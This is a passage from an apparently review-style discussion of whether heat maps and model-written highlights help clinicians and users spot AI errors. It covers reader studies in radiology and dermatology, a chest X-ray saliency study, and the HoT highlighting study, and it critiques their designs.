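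Many of the positive results are hard to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they were seeing the same images for the second time, which alone could have made them faster and more accurate. The maps also highlighted suspicious areas, so they may have helped the radiologists find tumours without helping them check the model. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

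*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* has the same problem with order of presentation. In the study, 50 dermatologists diagnosed images with AI support and later diagnosed the same images with explanations added. The study does at least compare AI support with and without explanations, which is the right comparison for judging what the explanations contribute. A stronger design would randomise the order and include enough wrong predictions to measure how many the clinicians catch.

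Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the reasoning behind such checks without human readers. They trained two networks to flag findings in chest X-rays and measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest. If a map that highlights the wrong place is a warning sign, this measure should separate false flags from correct ones.

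For the study's convolutional network, the heat-map measure did no better than chance at the hospital that supplied the training data, with an AUROC of 0.484. It reached 0.618 at two hospitals in Vietnam, but the network's own confidence did better at both sites (0.646 and 0.685). Adding the heat-map measure to a detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site and made it worse in Vietnam. A radiologist could notice more than whether a map falls on the chest, for example that it marks the wrong lung. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that a quick look at the map will reveal errors.

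*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for a radiology model. The system offers attention rollout alongside other heat maps because its maker considers agreement between methods more trustworthy than any single map. But agreement may not help much with finding errors. In Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, the scores from Grad-CAM and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, yet neither method could identify false flags at the training hospital.

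For documents, the closest study concerns highlights that a language model writes itself. In *HoT* (2025), the model marks the facts in a question that its reasoning refers to, and users decide whether its answer is right. The highlights reduced checking time by nearly 25%, but they tended to make users believe the answer was correct. This helps when the answer is right but makes errors easier to miss. A study of attention maps should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately, as *HoT* does.
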